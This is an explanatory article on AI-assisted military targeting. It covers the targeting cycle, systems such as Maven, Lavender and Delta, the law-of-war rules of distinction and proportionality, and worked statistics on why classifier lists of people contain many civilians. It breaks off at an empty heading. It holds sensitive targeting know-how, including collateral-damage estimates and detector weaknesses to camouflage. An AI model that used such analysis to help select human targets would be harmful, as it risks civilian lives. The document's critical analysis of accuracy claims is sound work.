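# The accuracy of AI-assisted strikes and the ethics of relying on them

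## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Targeting is how an armed force decides what to attack and by what means. The work before a strike can take weeks. Analysts watch a building, decide what it is and estimate who lives nearby, and a commander judges whether it is worth hitting. Over the past decade, armed forces have given parts of this work to artificial intelligence, chiefly to machine-learning programs, which learn patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Forces that use these programs often say the programs make their strikes more accurate.

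The targeting cycle is officers' term for the whole sequence from collecting intelligence to approving a strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides it into six phases. The commander sets objectives, the staff develop targets and then match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess what it achieved. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes much the same six phases for European forces. In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones.

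### One planned strike, step by step

In this section's example, an enemy unit may be storing rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. The warehouse is invented, but real military staffs follow the same steps.

Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted calls supply the data for a strike decision. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the video, and nobody reviewed some of the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Analysts also had to fetch data from incompatible systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, said his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing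 it. Software now combines the feeds on a single map.

Somebody then has to notice the warehouse. Analysts used to do this by eye, counting vehicles image by image. Now a computer-vision model, a program that has learned from labelled pictures, scans the images and draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle or a launcher, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. Other programs look for change. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional strike to illustrate real techniques. In it, algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The images show that the trucks are there, but not whether they carry rockets or flour.

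If the analysts think the warehouse is worth pursuing, they nominate it as a possible target. In the US system, this opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational details and legal information about the place. People used to assemble the candidates by hand, but software can now generate and rank them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe programs that reportedly put forward individuals because their daily movements and habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion. Ranking matters even when a human makes every later decision, because it affects which possible targets anyone looks at.

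Vetting comes next. It checks that the intelligence behind a nominated target is correct and current, for example whether a unit still uses a warehouse or whether a clinic has opened in the other half of the building. In US doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat vetting by the intelligence agencies as optional, for use on targets that the commander thinks analysts may have mischaracterised or that have both military and civilian uses. They reason that vetting every target would leave too little attention for the risky ones. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander either. A separate step, validation, then tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fire. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites.

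The staff now choose a weapon and make a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the civilians and civilian objects the strike will harm. In the US system, trained and certified specialists normally produce it. *Targeting*, a set of teaching slides (Van Hoofstat, 2017), shows five levels of estimate. The first four correspond to decreasing distances, from 500 metres down to 20, and the fifth is an estimate of casualties. One sample sheet, for a headquarters in a scenario set around Tripoli, gives level-five figures of 250 marked "D" and 12 marked "N", evidently day and night, and permits attack only at night. The building and the bomb are the same in both cases, but the forecast is about twenty times lower at night. An estimate can therefore be no better than the information about who is inside and when.

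According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), the US military's targeting software now offers AI tools for estimating collateral damage, among other tasks. Some commentators whom Blanchard and Bruun cite think the tools could improve these estimates, for instance by mapping the water and power systems that a blast would cut. Software also helps match the weapon to the target. It can rank the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition and is purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war.

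A military lawyer then advises the commander on whether the attack would be lawful, and the commander decides. Legal review shows fewer signs of automation than most steps, as the RUSI list has no entry for it or for vetting. But software helped to fill the folder that the lawyer reads.

The commander approves targets by signing a prioritised list, but sensitive targets are decided individually. According to Tollast and colleagues, someone with the authority must accept any remaining risk to civilians, and for the most sensitive targets this may be a minister. Requests used to go up the chain of command through separate systems and staffs. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an article on the targeting software of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, reports that the corps completed the review for sensitive targets within two hours in a January 2023 exercise.

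A pilot or gun crew releases the weapon, and getting the coordinates to them used to be laborious. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled eight or nine systems in which "humans were literally moving detections left and right". In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a single user works on one screen to pick a target the software has detected, compare the aircraft that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result.

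After the strike, analysts study new images to judge whether the warehouse needs a second attack. Software can compare images from before and after the strike and store the findings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this phase as checking how effective the preceding steps were. A strike can therefore be judged effective because it destroyed the roof and set the rockets on fire, before anyone has established who was in the house next door.

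### Planned targets and targets that appear

In military doctrine, deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, such as a warehouse. Staff know about these in advance and either schedule the attack or hold it ready on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a rocket launcher that rolls out of a garage and will be gone in ten minutes. The crew and staff still have to find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, engage and assess, but with whatever preparation already exists. Some targets of both kinds are also time-sensitive, meaning the chance to hit them is short. Tollast and colleagues write that a force must either give these targets priority or accept more risk.

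AI is most attractive to armed forces in this second kind of targeting, where there is the least time for checks. Campaigns against terrorist groups might involve one planned operation every few weeks and a few opportunistic strikes a day. A large war can produce hundreds of targets daily, and Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), drawing on interviews and observation of an exercise, reports that American army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand decisions in an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. No staff could examine each of those thousand targets as carefully as the warehouse was examined.

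### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Most of the software in the warehouse example is decision-support software, which finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide whether to strike. Blanchard and Bruun divide its functions into describing ("this is a truck"), forecasting ("the convoy will probably move tonight") and recommending ("strike this one first"). An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

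An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, made the same distinction between AI that supports the sequence of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it.

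The same weapon can count as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage what the radar has found, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Connecting systems can also change their class. Tollast and colleagues describe a possible chain in which a satellite detects something and a drone goes to look, then sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit with no person involved in between. Every component might count as decision support if a person were involved at that point. Even then, the machine's choice stands if the person approving each recommendation lacks the time or information to reject it, whatever the system's official class.

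### The systems by name

In 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo that set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations. The team, led by Cukor, became known as Project Maven. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, soon became the main contractor. The XVIII Airborne Corps then refined the resulting software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which developers revised it every 90 days alongside the soldiers who used it. Probasco counts at least 21 software and AI companies that took part. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the software a program of record, a permanent line in its budget.

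That software is the Maven Smart System, now the US military's main targeting platform, which NATO allies also use. It takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. The system produces a map of suspected targets and a ranking of the forces that could strike them, and it routes strikes for approval digitally. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions about the data in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's Claude has been used for this, but a contract dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 has made its future use uncertain.

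Israel's Gospel system uses surveillance and other intelligence to recommend buildings and other structures to attack. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that another system, Lavender, uses surveillance data on residents of Gaza to score how likely each is to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack.

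Ukraine's Delta is a shared map of the battlefield. It combines drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and soldiers' reports to show the positions of Russian and Ukrainian forces on screens at headquarters and near the front. A related platform, Avengers, uses AI to spot military equipment in the drone video.

### Three rules of the law of war

The main written source of the three rules below is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, but both accept the core of these rules as binding custom.

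Distinction requires those who plan and carry out attacks to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under the Protocol, if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar rule covers houses, schools and places of worship. A score that rates someone as "probably" a fighter therefore does not settle how much doubt may remain before the attacker must treat that person as a civilian.

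The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so whether a strike was proportionate depends on what the commander reasonably expected, not on how many civilians it killed.

The rule of precautions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and timing that minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Allies differ over how far the duty goes. In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) told planners to choose the target with the least risk of collateral damage when several offered a similar advantage. The Protocol has a comparable provision, but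 the United States entered a reservation stating that it did not subscribe to the doctrine's wording.

### The two claims

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting hold that better information spares civilians. Tollast and colleagues set out the reasoning, though they call the vision "elusive": algorithms process far more data about each target than people can, so a force should identify targets with more certainty, choose better weapons for the delicate ones and forecast civilian harm more accurately. Commanders often promise speed instead. In a March 2026 statement quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI could turn work of hours or days into seconds. The software does not determine whether staff use the saved time to check a target's surroundings or to strike more targets.

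Critics say that talk of accuracy conceals the harm done. An armed force can truthfully report that its weapons hit the targets it chose without revealing whether it chose correctly or who died nearby. Airwars and AI Now argue that human oversight and accountability are "steadily disappearing" as algorithms take over tasks from people. In their story, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a man whom software has scored seven out of ten. Outsiders have trouble testing these claims. Tollast and colleagues found little detailed public data on whether forces that use these systems in current wars still carry out the checks that the manuals describe.

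## What accuracy means at each step of a strike

An officer who calls a strike accurate may mean that the bomb landed near its aim point. A software company may mean that its program labelled most test pictures correctly, and an intelligence analyst may mean that most people on a list were fighters. These are different measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### Where the weapon lands

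The usual measure of accuracy for bombs, shells and missiles is circular error probable (CEP). The US Department of Defense's dictionary entry defines it as the radius of the circle within which half of a missile's projectiles should fall. With a CEP of 5 metres, half of the shots land within 5 metres of the circle's centre and half land further away.

How much further depends on the pattern of the misses. Webb (2012), in *Circular Probable Error for Circular and Noncircular Gaussian Impacts*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, starts with the simplest case, in which the shots centre on the aim point and their errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, in both directions. Then:

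CEP = √(2 ln 2) × σ ≈ 1.18σ

share of shots within a distance r = 1 − (½)^((r/CEP)²)

So with a 5-metre CEP, about 94 percent of shots land within 10 metres and nearly all within 15. Real misses don't always follow this pattern. If jamming sends three bombs in a hundred into the next street, the CEP hardly changes, because it is a median. Sandia National Laboratories found that the median miss distance was by far the best way to estimate CEP from test data with outliers, but a CEP estimated that way doesn't reveal the stray bombs.

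Specialists also disagree about where to centre the circle. Webb centres it on the aim point, but Haggstrom's 1979 RAND paper, *Sequential tests for circular probable error*, centres it on the middle of the impacts. If every bomb lands in a tight group 30 metres north of the aim point, the CEP is about 30 metres by Webb's definition and perhaps 3 by Haggstrom's.

The coordinates may be wrong too. Webb combines uncorrelated errors by squaring their standard deviations, adding the squares, and taking the square root. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 metres for the weapon's own scatter and 10 metres for the error in the target's coordinates. The total is √(4² + 10²), or 10.8 metres. Halving the weapon's scatter reduces the total only to 10.2 metres, because nearly all the error comes from the coordinates.

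Hit rate is simpler:

hit rate = weapons that strike the object aimed at ÷ weapons launched

The chance of a hit depends on the size of the target as well as on the weapon. If impact points follow a bell curve around the aim point, a weapon with a circular error probable (CEP) of 5 metres hits a circular target of 5-metre radius half the time and one of 10-metre radius 94 percent of the time. A bomb that strikes a bakery still counts as a hit if the crew aimed at the bakery because they mistook it for a barracks.

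Researchers who study image search use "hit rate" to describe detection rather than where a weapon lands. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), an experiment in which people looked for armed individuals in pictures, the hit rate is the share of real targets that the searcher found.

### What the software flags

A program that sorts people or objects into targets and non-targets can be right in two ways and wrong in two. It can flag a target or miss it, and it can flag a non-target or leave it alone. Four common measures use these counts:

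- detection rate = targets flagged ÷ all targets
- false alarm rate = non-targets flagged ÷ all non-targets
- positive predictive value = targets flagged ÷ everything flagged
- overall accuracy = (targets flagged + non-targets left alone) ÷ everything examined

Someone reviewing a list of nominations sees only what the software flagged, so the positive predictive value matters most to them. It can be far lower than the other three figures.

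In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters. A classifier with a 90 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate flags 27,000 of the fighters and 97,000 of the 970,000 civilians. About 22 percent of the 124,000 people on the list are fighters.

The classifier's overall accuracy is 90 percent, since it sorted 900,000 of the million people correctly. A program that flagged nobody would score 97 percent. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many people on the list were flagged by mistake. An "error rate" can be just as ambiguous. TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*, citing the *+972 Magazine* investigation, gives a rate of around 10 percent for Lavender. If that is the share of flagged people who were flagged by mistake, 10 in every 100 people on the list were wrongly included. If it is the share of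 all civilians who were flagged, the number could be 78 in 100, as in the invented territory.

The list is poor because civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1, so a small share of the civilians is still a lot of people. With D for the detection rate, F for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = D × b ÷ (D × b + F × (1 − b))

If the false alarm rate falls to 1 percent and the detection rate stays at 90 percent, the classifier flags 9,700 civilians, and about 74 percent of the people on the list are fighters. For fighters to make up 90 percent of the list, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.3 percent.

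*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a real classifier, COMPAS, which scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In a group where 17.3 percent went on to commit violent offences, 47 percent of those COMPAS flagged as violent did so. At a base rate of 3 percent, as in the invented territory, the projected figure is 12 percent.

The US National Security Agency has faced the problem on a much larger scale. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked NSA slides, describes a search for militants' couriers among about 55 million phone identifiers in Pakistan. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, one version had a reported false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, and another with more training data had a rate of 0.008 percent. At the first rate, about 99,000 people could be mislabeled, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*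 (2016), which treated each identifier as a person. At the second, the number is about 4,400. If the data contained 1,000 real couriers, an illustrative guess, the better version would find 500 of them, and about one in ten flagged phones would belong to a courier. An investigator with time to check that list might find it useful, but it would be a terrible basis for choosing whom to attack.

Analysts can raise the share of fighters among the people flagged by narrowing the search before the software runs. Suppose they look only at 1,000 people seen at a training camp, and half of them are fighters. The original classifier, with its 10 percent false alarm rate, now flags 450 fighters and 50 civilians, so 90 percent of the people flagged are fighters. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) applies the same reasoning to lie detectors, reporting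 that they do much better than chance in investigations of specific events but are too inaccurate for screening employees for a few spies.

The weak point in the training-camp example is its assumption that the false alarm rate stays at 10 percent. Civilians near a camp may resemble fighters more than civilians elsewhere do. Aid workers are a likely example, according to Just Security, a legal forum. They travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, work from secure compounds and talk regularly to armed groups to stay safe. Their false alarm rate could be much higher than the average over a million people.

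### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a person or object is flagged. In Airwars' fictional strike, the software classifies the man as a member of the opposing army because his score is seven and the threshold is seven. With a threshold of eight, it would have classified him as a civilian on the same evidence.

The table shows the same classifier applied to the invented territory at four thresholds. The scores of fighters and civilians are assumed to follow separate bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the original 90 and 10 percent.

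| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 29,400 | 600 | 296,000 | 9% |
| Low (the original setting) | 27,000 | 3,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| High | 17,800 | 12,200 | 9,700 | 65% |
| Very high | 9,000 | 21,000 | 970 | 90% |

The high setting cuts the false alarm rate to 1 percent, but the classifier then misses 12,200 fighters instead of 3,000. The earlier figure of 74 percent required a better classifier, which raised fewer false alarms while still detecting 90 percent of fighters. A force that only raises the threshold gets a smaller share of civilians on its list but loses targets. If commanders ask for more targets, staff can lower the threshold and produce them within minutes, but most of the additional names will be civilians.

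Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the polygraph review, described the same trade-off to IT World Canada. A low threshold labels many truthful people as deceptive, while a high one lets too many deceptive people pass. Statistics can show how many errors of each kind a threshold produces, but someone still has to decide how many missed fighters to accept to avoid wrongly flagging one civilian.

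Published test results often omit the detector's threshold. Researchers usually grade image detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a score that combines results across all thresholds. A force in the field uses one threshold at a time, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on detectors for cars, points out that mAP does not directly give the miss rate or the consequences of false alarms at a given threshold.

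### Whether a confidence score can be believed

Software often attaches a confidence to each label, such as "missile launcher, 90 percent". The score is calibrated if it matches the facts over many cases:

share of real targets among all items scored s = s

A program is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among a thousand objects it marks as launchers with 90 percent confidence, about 900 should be launchers. A well-calibrated program can still be wrong most of the time. If it reports 25 percent confidence and is right a quarter of the time, an analyst would know to distrust it.

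The US Air Force had the opposite experience with an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included in its December news digest. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate was 90 percent. He didn't say how many images were tested, so the figures are an officer's summary of one test. Still, this seems an especially bad failure for the person reading the screen, because the confidence score stayed high when it should have dropped.

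Even a calibrated score can produce different false alarm rates for different groups of civilians. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50 and 30 percent. A given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups, and at a common threshold the positive predictive values are close, at 73.1 and 68.5 percent, but the false alarm rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent. If the groups were two districts, a civilian in the district with more fighters would be nearly three times as likely to end up on the list.

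### Four steps in a row

A strike goes as intended only if every step does. Suppose staff identify the target correctly 90 percent of the time, the record of how the building is used is current 95 percent of the time, no unseen civilians are present 90 percent of the time and the weapon strikes its target 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all four succeed is:

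0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73

About 27 strikes in 100 go wrong, though no step fails more than one time in ten. In about 22 of those 27, the weapon hits what the crew aimed at. A perfect weapon would raise the success rate only from 73 to 77 percent, whereas improving the accuracy of identification from 90 to 99 percent would raise it to 80 percent.

The 90 percent for identification has to be a positive predictive value, because the chain begins with targets that the force has already chosen. Using a detection rate instead would give the wrong answer. In the invented territory, the detection rate was also 90 percent, but only 22 percent of the people flagged were fighters. If staff struck flagged people without further checks, about 18 percent of strikes would go as intended.

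In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) divides identification into legal qualification, classification and location, and looks for ways to reduce false positives at each stage. The program may search for a category of people who are not lawful targets, put a man in the wrong category, or track the right man's phone while his sister is carrying it. Better classification does not correct the first error, because the program would just find people in the wrong category more efficiently.

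Errors in real strikes are unlikely to be independent. Bad weather, for example, can obscure both the target and the people nearby. With the same four success rates, the share of strikes that go as intended could range from 70 percent, if no strike has more than one failure, to 90 percent, if the failures overlap as much as possible. Correlation can therefore raise the share, because the failures fall on fewer strikes.

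Its effect on cross-checks is much worse. Suppose the software and an analyst each misjudge 10 percent of targets. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same target only 1 percent of the time, and requiring them to agree removes nine-tenths of the software's mistakes. If both rely on the same old database entry, they may be wrong together up to 10 percent of the time, and at that rate the second check adds nothing. Agreement is therefore weak evidence when the sources got their information from the same place. A shared fault can also affect a whole list of targets, so a force may make the same mistake fifty times before anyone notices it.

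### Why results drop between the test and the field

Blanchard and Bruun use a standard definition of reliability, under which a reliable system works as intended for a given time in a given environment. A test result therefore applies to the environment in which the system was tested. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that when blur, noise or fog changes the images, the same threshold gives a different detection rate, positive predictive value and false alarm rate.

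Testers can measure the loss in accuracy if they change only the weather. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images for this purpose, with dust, fog, falling leaves, rain and snow. Each training set comes with 100 held-back images from the same conditions, so a developer can compare a detector's accuracy on those with its accuracy on 1,000 images of mixed weather. Real images are scarcer. Foggy Driving, which researchers use to test detectors in fog, has 101 images.

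Radar works at night and in nearly all weather, but test scores may also overstate how well its recognition software performs in real use. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of software that recognises objects in radar images, reports that recent methods score so high on the classic test sets that they leave little room for improvement. The sets remain useful for standardised comparison, but their limited range of scenes and imaging conditions may not reflect real use. Performance often falls when the radar looks down from a different angle or the vehicle has a different configuration. Even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echo.

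Enemies also try to cause errors, for example by camouflaging their vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 mAP out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most (to 54.1), followed by netting (60.4), then special paint and coverings meant to deceive several kinds of sensor (75.4). When the researchers used an image generator to add fake camouflage to some training pictures, the overall score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, still about 17 points below the original score on uncamouflaged ones.

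The vehicles in those pictures were mostly close up and easy to see. The detector had trouble telling similar types apart, and the types included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90. The test used one detector and 303 web images of camouflaged vehicles, mostly taken from the ground, so it doesn't show how large the drop would be from a drone. Practitioners seem to expect a drop. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in big offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

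Unrepresentative training data harms a program's accuracy before it is deployed. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, says programs are brittle because their training data has too much from one angle and too little from others. Armed forces have plenty of overhead imagery, but few pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from other angles. Data on people can be even scarcer. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who examined the SKYNET slides, said in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* that there were very few "known terrorists" on whom to train and test the program. Those who are known may also differ from those who have escaped notice. In Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, Ball added that developers normally test a program on records they kept out of its training, and that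 results obtained without this step are "ridiculously optimistic".

In the field, the force has no set of known correct answers to check its results against. Even visible damage is hard to count by machine. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) calculates that if 5 percent of a city's buildings are damaged, a program that finds every one of them still needs a false alarm rate below 0.58 percent for nine in ten of its damage reports to be correct. Establishing who was inside a building is much harder. The strike may have destroyed the documents and phones that would show who was there, and investigators may not be able to reach the site for months, if ever.

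Positive predictive value is easier to measure than a detection rate or a false alarm rate because it concerns people and places the force has looked at. A detection rate requires a count of the fighters the software never flagged, and a false alarm rate requires a count of all the civilians. Forces can only estimate these counts from samples, and small samples leave wide margins of error. If analysts check 50 flagged people and find that 45 are fighters, the true share could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 percent, even if the 50 were chosen at random. If the analysts judged those 50 from the same intercepts and images the software used, any mistake they share with it is recorded as a correct identification.

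## How well software identifies objects and sorts intelligence

Project Maven's first task, in 2017, was to build software to identify people, vehicles and buildings in the backlog of drone video.

### How a detector learns

To train a detector, people first draw a box around each object of interest in thousands of images and name it, for example "truck". The detector is a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in an image and produces its own boxes and names. A training program measures how far these differ from the human labels, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process with more images. After many rounds, the network can usually find trucks in images that nobody has labelled, if those images are similar enough to the ones it was trained on.

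For each object it finds, the finished detector returns four numbers that fix a box on the image, a class such as "truck", and a score such as 0.83. The score is the detector's confidence in the class, and it can be far too high, as it was in the Air Force test that Simpson described. The analyst's screen shows only boxes that score above a threshold. In the first version of Maven, a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then worked out the map coordinates of each boxed object. Analysts had previously done this by hand, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

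Good labels were hard to get. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms did better, though not all of them did well. The agency that now oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract just for labelling. Bad labels harm both training and testing. If half the labellers call a pickup with a mounted gun a "truck" and the other half call it a "weapon", the network can't learn a consistent answer, and testers can't reliably grade it against the same labels.

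Video adds another difficulty because the early detectors examined each frame separately. In Hendrix's interview with Manson, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson explained that the software might find a man in one frame and lose him in the next, making the on-screen marker flicker. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds him in 80 percent of frames misses him in six frames every second. Analysts found the flicker very distracting. They also had to decide whether to mark people with an outlined box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide what a man was carrying on his shoulder.

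Testers have to decide what to count. If a man is in view for ten seconds of video, or 300 frames, and the detector draws a box around him in 240 of them, it scores 80 percent if testers count frames and 100 percent if they count people. They must also decide how closely the box has to fit. A common rule requires the overlap between the detector's box and one drawn by a person to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A published figure of "80 percent accuracy" could be based on any of these choices.

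### Maven's published results

The first such figure came from a combat trial in December 2017. Software analyzing video from a small ScanEagle drone correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time in the first few days, according to a Defense One report carried by Government Executive. Just over a week into the trial, after several software updates, the figure was around 80 percent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the 80 percent figure and credited it to Defense One, so it is not independent evidence.

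The training video came from the Middle East, but the team deployed to a place with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, said the first five days in a new location were for adjusting the algorithm, and the team adjusted it six times in about eight days. The rise from 60 to 80 percent shows that quick retraining can help a lot, but the figures may overstate the gain if the team tested the software on footage similar to the footage used for the updates. The report doesn't say who did the scoring, how many objects there were or whether false alarms counted against the software.

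A later account of the first deployment is much less favorable, partly because of false alarms. The 2017 report placed the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, whereas Manson reported that the first algorithms went to a base in Somalia, so the two may not describe the same trial. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

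Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose the video contains 100 people and vehicles, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 100 bushes, shadows and goats. It has found 80 percent of the people and vehicles, but about 56 percent of its boxes are wrong. An officer reporting to the Pentagon could truthfully give the first number, while the analyst who has to look at all 180 boxes would care more about the second.

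As Maven spread, its detectors kept failing in new surroundings. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The software didn't recognise objects in snow and had trouble with tanks. It couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made it useless for judging whether a strike had worked.

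In response, the Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Manson described retraining overnight. Scores recovered, though she didn't say by how much. By May 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps, with Maven's help, was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. Those totals don't show how many of the targets the corps had identified correctly.

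The best-known comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which other outlets have repeated. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects in tests, while human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps identified 84 percent. A 2026 article in Military Times attributes the same figures to Pentagon data and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account says whether the people and the software examined the same images, how long the people had, or how often either flagged something that wasn't there.

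The comparison is also old. Military Times wrote that Maven "can" identify about 60 percent of objects, but the figure describes software from 2024 or earlier, which developers have since retrained or replaced. No newer overall figure seems to be public. The most recent evidence concerns ships. In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting a large set of images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, though a successful demonstration does not establish how often the algorithm works. Manson learned of many remaining problems, such as sea spray interrupting tracking when it hit the lens of a boat with only one camera, and said accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be".

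In the 2024 tests, the software was 24 percentage points less accurate than humans. This contradicts a member of the Maven team who told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human" when arguing that algorithms would prevent attacks on friendly forces. Manson also reported that the team struggled to compare the two, partly because it lacked a baseline for human performance, so the 84 percent figure for humans should be treated with some caution too.

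The team's better argument was that software can search areas no human staff could cover. The Modern War Institute (2026) similarly says that algorithms can outdo people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". Suppose 1,000 launchers are spread evenly over 10,000 images, and analysts have time for only 1,000 of the images. Those images contain 100 launchers, and analysts who find 84 percent of them find 84. Software that finds 60 percent but examines every image finds 600. Whether that helps depends on how many false detections come with the 600, since the same analysts have to check them all. No false alarm rate has been published for Maven.

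### Protected emblems

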